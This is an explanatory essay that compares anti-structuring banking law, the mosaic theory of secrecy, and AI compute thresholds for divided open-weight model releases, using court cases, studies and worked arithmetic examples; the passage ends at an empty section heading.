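# Rules against splitting activity below thresholds: the mosaic theory, anti-structuring law and divided AI releases

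## What does it mean to split activity below a threshold?

Many legal duties apply only above a threshold, a quantity that lawmakers set in advance. For example, a bank in the United States must file a report with the Treasury when a customer brings in more than $10,000 in cash. Splitting means dividing one activity into parts that each stay below the threshold. Some people split to avoid the duty and others because their business runs that way, and the two can look the same from the outside.

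Two areas of American law deal with pieces that matter more together than apart. Anti-structuring law makes it a crime to break up a sum of cash to keep a bank from reporting it. The mosaic theory, which government lawyers use to defend secrecy, holds that pieces of information that are harmless alone can reveal something sensitive when combined. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now face thresholds too, mostly based on the amount of computation that goes into a model. This raises the question of how the law should treat a developer who publishes several models that each fall below a threshold that one combined model would exceed.

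### Why laws use thresholds

Legislators usually find it hard to measure what worries them, such as whether cash came from a crime, so they set a threshold on something easy to count that tends to go along with it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes such thresholds as an initial filter. Regulators use a cheap measurement to set aside the many cases that almost certainly do not matter and keep expensive scrutiny for the rest, which saves money for both regulators and those they regulate. The US Environmental Protection Agency starts an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant has passed a set concentration, and does the thorough study only if it has. The EU's Digital Services Act requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. The EU's data protection law uses a vaguer threshold, processing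 "on a large scale", which is harder to evade but also harder to obey.

A filter like this is deliberately crude. Heim and Koessler see a trade-off between how easily officials can measure something and how closely it tracks the risk, and they would attach only fairly light duties to the crude measures.

Every such line also gives people a reason to split. The full duty applies to a customer with $10,001 and none of it to a customer with $10,000, so anyone near the line gains by ending up just under it. If the harm depends on the total, splitting does not reduce the harm. The legal scholar Sandra Wachter, quoted in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025), argues that AI thresholds give providers an incentive to tune models to fall below the line "without necessarily making those models less dangerous". Heim and Koessler, however, argue that with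 a given training method, a developer who uses less computation gets a weaker model, so staying under the line also lowers the risk. This is a fair point when a developer shrinks one model, but not when a developer spreads the same computation over several. Likewise, a customer who deposits less cash lowers the total only if they don't deposit the rest the next day.

Inflation also pushes more ordinary trade up towards a fixed threshold, so more people end up with deposits just below it without ever having thought about it. The $10,000 line dates from 1970. Nicholas Anthony of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that wants the line raised, points out that the Supreme Court accepted it in the 1970s because the sum was then "abnormally large"; it would have bought two Corvettes. In July 2026 lawmakers of both parties pressed the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN)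 to raise it, as Roland (2026) reported in *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*. By September the Treasury was considering higher thresholds, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026).

AI thresholds go out of date faster. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computation used to train notable models grows about fourfold a year, so a fixed threshold covers more and more developers. Meanwhile, better algorithms let models below the threshold do what once required a model above it.

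### What a rule against splitting has to settle

Anyone writing a rule that combines split activity has to decide what to count, whose acts to add together, over what period, and whether the person's reason for splitting matters. Most of the possible answers leave some way to evade the rule.

A threshold rule has to specify what it counts. The bank rule counts currency, while the AI rules count the computation used to train a model. *Beyond Training* (2026), which compares the existing AI regimes, finds that none of them attaches duties to inference, the computation used to run the finished model. A developer can therefore reduce the computation that counts without splitting anything, by shifting work from training to inference. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more computation for inference usually reduces the training computation needed by a factor of about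 100.

A threshold rule must also specify whose acts to add together. A bank must combine cash transactions that it knows to be "by or on behalf of any person", and must treat all its domestic branches as one institution. An early FinCEN ruling starts from the same test of what the bank knows in the case of a customer whose cash went into several accounts on the same day, one of them for a wholesale food business. The rule does not combine deposits at two unrelated banks. The bank is a gatekeeper, an intermediary that sees the activity and has duties to check or report it. A rule for adding acts together can cover only what some gatekeeper can see.

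The period over which transactions are added up depends on the business. For a bank it is one business day, and weekend and holiday deposits count towards the next business day. A shop or other trade that takes cash from its customers adds up related payments over 12 months (GPO, 2013). The difference makes some sense, because instalments on a single car belong together even when they are months apart, while a grocer's takings on Monday and Tuesday come from separate sales.

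The law has two basic tests for split activity. An aggregate test adds the parts together and applies the threshold to the total, whatever the person intended. An intent test penalises splitting only if its purpose was to evade the threshold. Structuring is splitting activity to evade a reporting threshold.

### Three ways to bank $27,000

Suppose someone has $27,000 in cash and makes three deposits of $9,000 at one bank on a Monday. The federal regulation *Aggregation*, in the government's online code (the eCFR), supplies the aggregate test. If the bank knows that the deposits are by or for one person, it must treat them as a single transaction:

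$9,000 + $9,000 + $9,000 = $27,000 > $10,000

So the bank files a report. Why the customer came three times makes no difference to that, and the report accuses nobody of anything. (A customer who came three times in the hope of avoiding the report may still have committed a crime, because the law also punishes attempts.)

If the customer instead makes the deposits on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, each day's total is $9,000 and the aggregate test is not met. FinCEN's *Suspicious Activity Reporting (Structuring)* (2005) confirms that banks need not add deposits from different business days for the cash report, but that the deposits are still structuring if the customer meant to avoid it. The statute, *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, applies to a person who acts "for the purpose of evading" the report, so deposits on separate days break this law only if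 the customer had that purpose.

The third case is a shop that takes in $9,000 a day. The owner deposits the takings every evening, and by Wednesday the account has received $27,000. The owner has done nothing wrong, because there was never a sum of $27,000 to break up. Yet the bank's records show the same three deposits as they did for the structurer. The FFIEC's *Appendix G*, part of the federal banking agencies' shared manual, warns banks not to assume structuring when a customer deposits $9,900 on Monday and $9,900 on Wednesday. It says they should look at the account's history and what else they know about the customer.

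Lawmakers could try to avoid inquiring into motive by lengthening the aggregation window from a day to a week. This would catch structurers, at least for a while, but it would also produce a weekly report on every honest shop that deposits more than $10,000 in cash a week, and a patient structurer would learn to wait eight days between deposits. Any aggregate test has limits like this, in time or in the range of institutions it covers, and people can split their activity to stay within them. The intent test avoids this problem because the definition that the FFIEC quotes covers any amount, on one or more days, at one or more institutions. But intent is hard to prove. Often the only evidence is little more than a row of deposits just under $10,000, and an honest trader with steady takings of that size will look guilty.

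### Hidden totals and assembled wholes

In structuring, the splitter has the full $27,000 before going to the bank, knows the figure, and splits it to hide the total. A mosaic has no total until an outsider puts the pieces together. David Pozen's 2005 Note in the *Yale Law Journal*, *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act*, describes the theory as a basic precept of intelligence gathering: items of little use alone gain significance when an analyst compares them and sees how they relate. An agency may have produced this mosaic effect by releasing the items years apart, for good reasons, without knowing what they would reveal together. Examining the agency's purpose then doesn't help, because it had no bad one. Adding up the items doesn't help much either, because facts have no common unit as dollars do.

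Applying the mosaic theory means predicting what an outsider, who may already hold other pieces, could work out, and a prediction is much harder to check than a sum. Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, distinguishes the idea that information can become significant in combination, which nobody disputes, from the theory's usual use, which is to argue for a particular outcome. According to Just Security, a site on national security law, its most familiar uses are to justify classifying documents and to refuse requests under the Freedom of Information Act, the US law that lets the public ask for government records. Officials can also classify a collection of unclassified items because together they reveal something that none reveals alone, a practice known as classification by compilation.

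### Models, weights and open releases

For the purposes of these rules, an AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, in a fixed arrangement. The weights determine how the model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Developers set the weights through training, in which they run huge amounts of text or other data through the model and adjust the weights when the output is wrong. A product can contain more than one model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that ChatGPT is a system that combines several models of different sizes with a chat interface, web access and other parts.

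Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model is a systemic-risk model, with the strictest duties, once its cumulative training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, a common AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed, so it would need about a thousand years to reach that threshold. Developers reach it in weeks or months by running tens of thousands of chips or more. In 2024 Heim and Koessler estimated that renting that much computation would cost roughly $7 million, which a well-funded company could afford.

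Some developers keep their weights private and let customers send requests over the internet. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and change the model. Researchers and small firms benefit a good deal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* stresses that nobody can take such a release back, because a hosting site can remove its own copy but not the copies people have already saved. Users can also remove the safeguards more easily. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), advanced open-weight models tend to trail the best private ones by only several months.

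Suppose a developer publishes three open-weight models, each trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP. None passes the 10^25 threshold, but together they total 2.7 × 10^25. Someone then downloads all three and combines them, either by merging their trained parameters into one model (model merging) or by building a system that sends each request to the model best suited to it. Should the law treat the three releases as one?

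The arithmetic is the same as in the cash example, which may make it misleading. Three deposits of $9,000 are worth $27,000, but whether three models can do what one model trained with three times the compute of each can do is an empirical question that adding up FLOP can't answer. Heim and Koessler call training compute a very crude proxy for risk even for a single model.

It is also unclear which of the two doctrines fits the developer. A company that planned one large model and split the project into three to stay under the threshold has hidden a total, much as the depositor did. A company that published a coding model in spring and a chemistry model in autumn, and then found that a stranger had combined them, looks more like the agency whose documents an analyst pieced together. AI lawyers would call the stranger a downstream modifier, meaning someone other than the original developer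 who changes a released model. Many real cases would probably be harder to classify, because developers ordinarily release more than one model. OpenAI, for example, released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. The period over which to count releases is also harder to choose. A bank's counting period ends with the business day, but published weights stay in circulation, and a model from two years ago can still be combined with a new one.

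Writers on AI governance have borrowed from the law on structuring cash deposits, though mostly to address training. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) applies the word "structuring" to customers who spread a training run over several data centres or cloud companies to evade the rules. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls the practice "compute structuring". In both papers, someone conceals a total that exists, so the analogy with the depositor is close. Pistillo and Villalobos discuss a case slightly closer to the three models. They observe that the AI Act leaves a gap when a developer enlarges an existing model and both versions stay below the threshold. Applying these arguments to finished models that a developer publishes separately would extend them, and would need separate justification.

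One such reason applies even if nobody combines the models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* discusses marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. Each release may add an acceptable amount of risk, but several together can still add up to a substantial total. They could come from a dozen companies, none of which has split its own activity.

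## When do harmless facts add up to a secret?

Executive Order 13526, *Classified National Security Information* (Obama, 2009), governs US federal secrecy and allows classification by compilation. Under section 1.7(e), officials may classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if it "reveals an additional association or relationship". The association or relationship must itself qualify for classification, and the individual items must not already reveal it.

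### The compilation rule

Suppose an agency holds three unclassified lists: the addresses of its warehouses, the routes of a haulage firm, and the goods that the firm carries in refrigerated lorries. Anyone with all three can work out which warehouse holds the country's reserve of smallpox vaccine, though no single list shows it. That link is the additional association the rule requires. Without one, a collection of harmless facts stays unclassified however large it gets, so the rule differs from the aggregate test that banks use.

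The association must then meet the same standard as any other secret. An official with the authority to classify must make the decision, and the government must own, produce or control the information. The information must also fall into one of eight categories, such as weapons systems, intelligence sources or the vulnerabilities of infrastructure. The official must conclude that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and must be able to identify or describe the damage. If the official has significant doubt about the need to classify the information, it must not be classified.

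Because the items must not already reveal the association, officials cannot use compilation to avoid judging each item on its own. If the list of goods already names the warehouse, combining it with other items reveals nothing new, and officials have to decide whether the list itself is secret.

The order contains an intent test, but it applies only to the official who classifies information. That official may not do so to conceal a violation of law, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition.

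The rule is also narrower than it looks. Once an agency has released information, it can reclassify it only under strict conditions, including that the information can be recovered without drawing undue attention. An agency that has published two of the lists can therefore protect the vaccine only by holding back the third. But the third list is harmless on its own, and section 1.7(e) allows officials to classify the compilation, not each item in it. *Defense and Deference* (Perlin 2020) explains that an earlier order, number 12958, dealt with this directly by covering information that would cause damage "either by itself or in the context of other information". The 2009 order dropped those words, but courts have continued to accept the argument.

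No later order seems to have changed the rule. In April 2026 an FBI classification official still relied on Order 13526 in a declaration for a lawsuit over government records (Napier, 2026).

### How the argument reached the courts

Judges had accepted the mosaic argument decades before the 2009 order. Victor Marchetti left the CIA in 1969 and planned a book about it, and the agency sued to enforce the secrecy agreement he had signed. In *United States v. Marchetti* (1972), a federal appeals court held that he had to submit his writing to the CIA, which could remove classified material that was not already public. The judges doubted that a court could second-guess the classification, because a reader often has to know many other items to see why one matters: "What may seem trivial to the uninformed, may appear of great moment". The book came out in 1974 with 168 passages left blank.

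*Halkin v. Helms* (1978) extended the argument to people who had never signed a secrecy agreement. Opponents of the Vietnam War sued over the National Security Agency's interception of their international messages. The government invoked the state secrets privilege, which keeps sensitive evidence out of a lawsuit, and refused to confirm whether it had intercepted anything. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, agreed. It compared modern intelligence work to building a mosaic, and reasoned that a list of people whose messages the agency had intercepted would help foreign analysts work out which channels it monitored. The plaintiffs could not prove their case without showing that their messages had been intercepted, so the ruling largely ended it.

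Most later disputes arose under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), whose Exemption 1 lets agencies withhold properly classified records. In 1973 the Supreme Court ruled that courts could not check whether a classification was proper. Schulhofer's *Access to National Security Information Under the US Freedom of Information Act* recounts how Congress reversed this the following year, over President Ford's veto, and required judges to decide the question afresh. But the legislators also said they expected courts to give "substantial weight" to agencies' affidavits, and within a few years most courts were deferring to agencies again.

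The mosaic argument made it easier for courts to defer to the government. In *Halperin v. CIA* (1980), the plaintiffs asked how much the agency had paid in legal fees. Schulhofer reports that the D.C. Circuit saw no apparent way the figures could endanger anyone, but let the CIA withhold them. A fee, like a piece of a jigsaw puzzle, might help someone identify a covert transaction when combined with "other small leads".

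The Supreme Court approved this reasoning in *CIA v. Sims* (1985). The requesters wanted the names of the researchers and institutions behind MKULTRA, a Cold War programme in which the CIA paid for research on controlling human behaviour, some of it on people who did not know they were subjects. The Court held that a statute protecting intelligence sources covered the researchers. It also let the CIA withhold the institutions' names, because an observer could use a university's name to identify the researcher. *Sims* was not an Exemption 1 case, but according to Schulhofer it strengthened deference in Exemption 1 cases too, because the Court called the CIA's judgements about harm "worthy of great deference".

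After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the government detained more than a thousand people and refused to release a full list of their names. In *Center for National Security Studies v. Department of Justice* (2003), it defended the refusal under an exemption for law enforcement records, arguing that a complete list would show al-Qaeda how the investigation was going and which of its members were still free. A trial judge had ordered the names released, but the D.C. Circuit reversed the order by two votes to one. In a passage that Perlin quotes, the majority "found it unwise to undertake searching judicial review" of such predictions. The dissenting judge, David Tatel, objected that the court had accepted vague predictions about everyone on the list without asking whether they held for each person.

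Judges sometimes rejected the mosaic argument. In 2002 two appeals courts considered the government's policy of closing certain immigration hearings to the public, which officials defended on mosaic grounds. One court upheld the closures, partly because of judges' "inability to see the mosaic" (quoted in Perlin). The other struck them down because the government could use the same argument to close any hearing, including a criminal trial. The Supreme Court never resolved the conflict.

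### The FBI's test

All these rulings rest on a prediction about what an outsider could piece together, and the FBI once tried to test it. In 1982 its director, William Webster, published an article about a test called "Operation Mosaic". According to the D.C. Circuit's 2019 opinion in *Shapiro v. United States Department of Justice*, Webster argued that records that looked innocuous when the FBI released them could be combined with records released at another time, or with what the requester already knew, to expose sources or investigations. He thought the effect was perhaps greatest in work on organised crime and foreign counterintelligence.

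The FBI's test would be useful evidence if anyone could examine it. Gradecki's records request, *Operation Mosaic* (2016), said the test used documents that the FBI had already released. According to the request, the FBI concluded that someone could combine them to find out protected facts, such as an informant's identity. Gradecki said the bureau had never made the results public, and the FBI replied that it had no responsive documents. The date is also uncertain. Gradecki placed the test in the late 1970s or early 1980s, while the Department of Justice's *Shapiro v. DOJ* (2018) puts it in the mid-to-late 1970s and describes it as a "research and public relations effort".

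Ryan Shapiro, who had also requested the records, sued the FBI. In its first search, the bureau had marked some files as responsive, but it later told Shapiro that they were irrelevant or that it had destroyed them. It had also found three files containing the words "Operation Mosaic" and dismissed them as "counterintelligence and organized crime information", the two fields that Webster had singled out. The D.C. Circuit ruled that the FBI's explanation was inadequate and sent the case back for a better one.

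To judge the test, a reader would need to know how many documents the analysts had, how long they took and how often they named the wrong person. The wrong names matter because an analyst who lists twenty possible informants, one of them real, has learned something, but far less than Webster's summary suggests. Without these details, Operation Mosaic is evidence of little more than the FBI's belief in the effect.

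### A journalist and the hydrogen bomb

The best-known case of an outsider assembling public facts is that of Howard Morland, a freelance journalist who set out in the late 1970s to explain how a hydrogen bomb works. He had no access to classified documents, so he read encyclopaedias and technical literature, toured weapons plants and interviewed people who worked in the field. He then wrote an article for *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin.

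The government sued to stop publication. The classification system was little help because it covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls, and Morland had written the article himself. Officials relied instead on the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts information about nuclear weapon design regardless of who produces it. They conceded that much of the article was already public but said that nobody had published its central concepts together. In March 1979 Judge Robert Warren issued an injunction. He accepted that the article did not give full instructions for building a bomb, but thought that it might help a medium-sized country build one sooner and that wrongly allowing publication could do irreversible harm.

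The injunction lasted about six months. During that time a researcher working for the defence found a government report about bomb design on the open shelves of a public library at Los Alamos, where officials had put it by mistake. Charles Hansen, a programmer who collected material on nuclear weapons, set out much the same ideas in a letter to a senator, and a newspaper in Madison printed it on September 16. The government dropped the case the next day. *The Progressive* ran Morland's article in November and his correction in December.

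Morland showed that a determined amateur could assemble much of the picture from open sources. This also weakened the case for the injunction, since other people could do the same and a court order against him wouldn't bind them. The government still had an easier task than in most mosaic cases, because it could point to a finished article, name the concepts in it and explain to a judge what a foreign weapons programme might gain. An agency that withholds a single document under FOIA usually has no assembled picture to show.

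### Can anyone refute a mosaic claim?

In an abstract reprinted by Free Government Information, Pozen accepts that the mosaic theory is "essentially valid" but objects that agencies have applied it in ways nobody could prove wrong, which leaves it open to abuse. If an agency swears that a fact might be useful to an adversary who holds certain other facts, the requester cannot reply that no such adversary exists, or that the other facts are harmless, without knowing what those facts are. The absence of visible harm after a release also proves little, since the adversary may not have acted yet.

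The argument could also cover almost any fact. Schulhofer lists secrecy claims that courts have accepted, including those for the CIA's total budget for 1947 and intelligence briefings written for President Lyndon Johnson. In another case, the CIA refused to release any of the information it had taken from public sources. An appeals court upheld the refusal, reasoning that an official sorting the harmless items from the rest "may miss some clue that foreign intelligence services would catch".

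Jaffer points out that the government has used the same theory to justify withholding its own information, silencing people who would otherwise have a right to speak, as in *Marchetti*, and collecting information that people would otherwise keep to themselves. Jaffer's article does not try to settle whether these uses are legitimate.

The government replies that a judge sees one document, while the agency sees many and knows something of what foreign intelligence services are looking for. This is true, and courts have adopted a lenient standard because of it. According to the Department of Justice's *Exemption 1*, a 2009 chapter of its guide to FOIA, the D.C. Circuit requires little "beyond a plausible assertion" that information is properly classified.

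But knowing more doesn't make an agency a fair judge of when secrecy outweighs openness. Schulhofer argues that officials have strong bureaucratic reasons to prefer secrecy, and that judges are better placed to weigh the value of openness and can call on experts for the rest. Perlin describes a lawsuit over records of the failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran, which the *Washington Post* requested in 1981. Seven years into the lawsuit, a special master (an outsider appointed by the court) reviewed a sample of the withheld documents, and the Defense Department then agreed to reconsider. The papers it released included the text of an Associated Press news report.

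Two parts of the government's position are also in tension. Courts defer to the agency because it can see how separate items fit together, but the ruling on public sources rested on the risk that the agency's own staff would miss this. If the experts can't tell which items are dangerous, their expertise is a weak reason to trust their judgment about any particular item.

The FBI did better than this in an earlier lawsuit by Shapiro, who had filed a huge number of requests about its domestic terrorism investigations. He also asked for the search slips, the internal forms on which FBI staff record what each search turned up. The bureau first tried to withhold all such processing records from the previous 25 years. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected that policy as inconsistent with FOIA, according to its 2017 opinion in *Shapiro et al v. Department of Justice*. The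 FBI then made a narrower claim about cases where it tells a requester that it has no records. If Mr Jones is an informant, the FBI may need to give that answer to anyone who asks about him, but the search slip could show that a file existed. Lawfare reported that the court let the FBI withhold slips case by case, because Shapiro had made so many requests that he might be able to piece together the protected facts.

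That claim was specific about the pieces, the person who might combine them and the conclusion that person would reach, so a judge could at least ask whether the slip would reveal the file. A judge has nothing comparable to check in a claim that some unknown adversary might do something with the CIA's 1947 budget.

### Asking agencies for a probability

Perlin proposes a different remedy, a probability requirement, under which an agency that withholds classified records under FOIA would have to estimate the chance that disclosure would harm national security. The agency could give a range, and it could show the estimate to the judge alone if publishing it would itself do harm. Classification levels reflect only how bad the damage would be: "damage" for confidential information, "serious damage" for secret and "exceptionally grave damage" for top secret. Officials never have to estimate numerically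 how likely that damage is.

Perlin bases the case for the change on a study of court decisions made after the 2009 order. Perlin scored the government's written justifications from 0, for boilerplate, to 3, for those that described a concrete harm and explained how disclosure would cause it. Ten Yale students scored a sample without knowing the study's purpose, and their average scores matched Perlin's. The table shows how the courts ruled.

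| Quality of justification | Decisions | Government won | Court left it open or asked for more | Government lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clearly inadequate) | 21 | 16 (76%) | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 26 | 18 (69%) | 7 | 1 |
| 2 | 18 | 15 (83%) | 3 | 0 |
| 3 (clearly adequate) | 41 | 35 (85%) | 4 | 2 |

The government lost outright in 5 of 106 decisions, and it won three-quarters of the time with justifications that failed the courts' lenient standard. Perlin found no statistically significant link between the quality of the justification and the result, and concludes that courts largely rubber-stamp these claims.

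The high success rate of bad justifications is a stronger finding than the lack of a link between quality and success, which rests on small groups. The government's success rate was 9 percentage points higher with the best justifications than with the worst, but a rough 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about -12 to +30 points, so quality could make no difference or matter quite a lot. Some of the badly defended documents may have deserved their classification anyway, though Perlin's complaint is about the process and doesn't depend on that. The study also covers all disputes under Exemption 1, so it can't show whether judges defer more when an agency makes a mosaic argument.

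Would a probability help? It would at least force an agency to break its prediction into parts. For a mosaic claim these might be:

P(damage) = P(an adversary has the other pieces) × P(it combines them correctly) × P(damage follows)

If an official put these probabilities at 10%, 20% and 50%, each assuming the one before, multiplying them would give 1%. A judge who knows nothing about intelligence could still ask where the 10% came from. Perlin sets no cut-off, so 1% might justify withholding an informant's name but not the text of a 1965 treaty negotiation.

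Perlin answers the objection that such estimates are too hard by noting that insurers and investors make them all the time. The comparison is somewhat weak, because insurers learn from claims, whereas an agency that withholds a document never finds out what would have happened if it had released it. Perlin would have inspectors general check that the estimates are honest, but an honest estimate can still be badly wrong. Perlin also cites some evidence that telling people a disaster is unlikely does little to reduce their fear of it.

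For mosaic claims there is a more awkward problem. Suppose an agency considers a thousand documents one at a time and correctly estimates that each has a 0.1% chance of causing harm. No judge would withhold any of them on that basis. But if the risks are independent, the chance that at least one causes harm is:

1 - 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

A probability for each document would therefore have the same weakness as any threshold applied to one piece at a time. The agency would need to estimate how much each release adds to what is already public, which requires some measure of cumulative disclosure. Requiring a probability would still be better than accepting unsupported assertions, as courts do now, mainly because the other side would have a specific estimate to challenge.

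### The same argument against the police

Criminal defendants have used the theory against the government. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and the police usually need a warrant for anything that counts as a search. Following a car on a public road traditionally did not count, because anyone could have seen the car. In *United States v. Maynard* (2010), the D.C. Circuit held that police did conduct a search when they tracked the car of Antoine Jones, a nightclub owner, by GPS for 28 days. The judges reasoned that one visit to a doctor reveals little about a woman, but the same visit followed by a trip to a baby shop reveals much more. They cited the government's own mosaic theory and quoted the sentence from *Marchetti*, repeated in *Sims*, about what "may seem trivial to the uninformed".

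The case went to the Supreme Court as *United States v. Jones* (2012). All nine justices agreed that the police had conducted a search, but the majority relied on the simpler ground that they had physically attached a device to the car. Five justices, in two separate opinions, were sympathetic to the idea that long-term tracking is different in kind from short-term tracking. Justice Samuel Alito wrote for four of them that the line was "surely crossed before the 4-week mark", but he did not say where it was.

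The law professor Orin Kerr objected in *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (2012) that no one could say when a series of lawful police steps becomes a search. Courts had always asked whether each step was a search on its own. Under the mosaic theory they consider the steps together, so a court has to decide how many days of surveillance are too many and whether a pause restarts the count. It also has to decide whether to combine GPS data with phone records or visual surveillance, and whether to exclude all the evidence or only what police gathered after the surveillance became a search. An officer six days into surveillance can't know whether that has happened yet. Kerr concluded that courts should reject the theory and leave legislatures to set limits, since a statute can specify a number of days.

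*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) partly supported this. Investigators had obtained 127 days of records showing which phone masts a robbery suspect's phone had used, with almost 13,000 location points. The Supreme Court held by five votes to four that obtaining these records was a search, and added that seven days of them would be enough. It did not decide whether a shorter period would be.

In June 2026 the Court ruled on a much shorter period. After a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000, police obtained a geofence warrant requiring Google to identify phones that had been near the scene. The data on the suspect, Okello Chatrie, covered two hours, according to ZwillGen's *Supreme Court Holds Geofence Warrants Are Fourth Amendment Searches* (2026). The Court held by six votes to three, with Alito among the dissenters, that obtaining this data was a search (The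 Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Chatrie v. United States* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that police intrude on a person's privacy when they demand such records, "even though for only a limited time". Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records* (2026) notes that the majority left the lower courts to decide whether this warrant was valid.

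*Chatrie* extends *Carpenter*, but it arguably has less to do with mosaics. If two hours of location history are private, courts need not decide how many days add up to a search. This removes Kerr's difficulty for one kind of record. It also removes a reason to split requests, because the records are protected from the start. A seven-day threshold would have given the police a reason to ask for six days, or for several short periods. But the police now need a warrant, or an exception to the warrant requirement, even for small requests that may reveal very little. Kerr's questions still have no good answer for surveillance in public, where anyone may still watch for the first hour.

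Even so, the mosaic argument is stronger in these cases than in most FOIA cases. In *Maynard* the court knew who held the pieces, what they were and how the police had used them, because the prosecution had presented the pattern of Jones's movements to a jury. An agency resisting a records request usually asks the court to imagine who might hold the other pieces, what they are and how they could be used.

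### What cheaper assembly changes

Morland spent months on the hydrogen bomb, and whoever put together the FBI's old releases presumably spent a long time reading. The need for that labour protected a good deal of scattered information, and language models have greatly reduced it. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Robin Staab and colleagues gave models Reddit users' public comments and asked them to infer facts such as each person's location, age and income. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time, at roughly a hundredth of the cost of human investigators. People rarely state these facts outright, but the models inferred them from details such as a local road junction or a dated bit of slang.

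Simon Lermen, Daniel Paleka and colleagues went further in *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) and tried to match anonymous accounts to other profiles of the same person. Their system extracts identifying details from a person's posts, searches a large pool of candidates for similar profiles, then uses a language model to compare the most likely ones and reject poor matches. At its best, it found 68% of the true matches, and 90% of the matches it proposed were correct. The best older method, which used no language model, found almost none at that accuracy.

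These experiments are about private individuals, and working out where a Reddit user lives is very different from working out how an intelligence agency operates. But they weaken a common objection to mosaic claims, that nobody would go to the trouble of combining the pieces. In the formula above, the chance that an adversary combines the pieces correctly has gone up, for amateurs as well as foreign services. Agencies could reasonably argue that this justifies withholding more, which is worrying because the theory is already broad enough to cover the CIA's budget for 1947.

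The same tools could also make the claims easier to check. Before refusing a request, an agency could give a model the disputed document along with everything already public, see what it infers, and repeat the test without the document. The difference between the results would be evidence of what the document adds, and a judge could examine it in private. The test would resemble Operation Mosaic, but with a written record of the results. It would not settle every case, because a foreign service may hold pieces that are not public, and a later model may draw inferences that the current one missed.

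## Can the harm from combined disclosures be measured?

Judges who hear a mosaic claim have no way to measure how much a set of harmless facts reveals when combined. Computer scientists faced the same problem in the 1980s, when they designed databases for users with different security clearances. They had to define the problem precisely enough for software to enforce a rule.

### Aggregation and inference

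*NCSC Technical Report*, a survey by Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues for the US National Computer Security Center, distinguishes aggregation from inference. Aggregation, which the survey defines using a 1989 paper by Teresa Lunt, occurs when an organisation treats a collection of items as more sensitive than any item in it. The usual example is an intelligence agency's telephone book, which is classified even though each entry is unclassified. Inference occurs when users deduce information they are not allowed to see from information they are. For example, a clerk who is not allowed to look up anyone's salary can still work out what a colleague earns if the clerk is allowed to look up each employee's pay grade and the salary for each grade.

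Inference is easier to define than aggregation because somebody has already named the forbidden conclusion, whereas with aggregation often nobody has. Ashby and colleagues ask what the telephone-book rule is meant to protect. It might be the size of the agency, the strength of each branch or the names of a few special employees, and each would need a different rule. They describe the same problem with a list of Army units, where it is hard to get anyone to say how many units the list can include before it becomes secret. If the aim is to hide fighting strength, the combat units alone would reveal it, and a reader might also be able to estimate it from the communications units.

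Motro, Marks and Jajodia argued in *Aggregation in Relational Databases* (1994) that it should be possible to name the specific secrets in a database and control how much of each gets out. Once someone does this, most aggregation problems become inference problems, since the telephone book is sensitive only because of what a reader could deduce from it. The reader's outside knowledge remains a difficulty. Many researchers assumed that users knew only what was in the database. This assumption made the problem manageable but, as Ashby and colleagues say, it does not describe a real adversary.

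### Solving for the hidden numbers

Statistical agencies have a better-defined secret, namely what each person or business told them, and they mostly publish numbers. Dwork (2026), in *An American privacy emergency*, a blog post with six co-signatories, gives an example of how totals can combine. A county has two towns, North Bend and South Bend, each with one brewery and one bottling company. To protect the four businesses, the agency publishes only totals that cover two of them at a time. With invented numbers, these might be:

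| Published total | Employees |
|---|---|
| Both North Bend businesses | 17 |
| Both South Bend businesses | 28 |
| Both breweries | 32 |
| The two publicly owned firms (North Bend brewery, South Bend bottler) | 20 |

The last two totals both include the North Bend brewery, and between them they also include both South Bend businesses. So the brewery's workforce is:

(32 + 20 − 28) ÷ 2 = 12

The other three figures follow by subtraction. An official who checked each total separately would have passed all four.

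One remedy is to add small errors to the published numbers. *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy* (Dinur and Nissim, 2003) shows how large the errors must be. In its model, each of n people has one secret bit, such as whether they have a disease, and an analyst can ask how many people in any chosen group have it. The paper proves that if the errors are much smaller than √n, an efficient algorithm can recover almost the whole database from enough answers. For 10,000 people, √n is 100, so errors of two or three people either way give almost no protection.

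To see why, imagine an attacker testing a candidate list that is wrong about 1,000 people. In a randomly chosen group, some of those mistakes raise the count and others lower it. They mostly cancel, but the count is typically still off by about 15. If the agency's answers are off by only two or three, the attacker can tell that the list is wrong and discard it. After enough questions, only nearly correct lists are left.

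### A running account of disclosure

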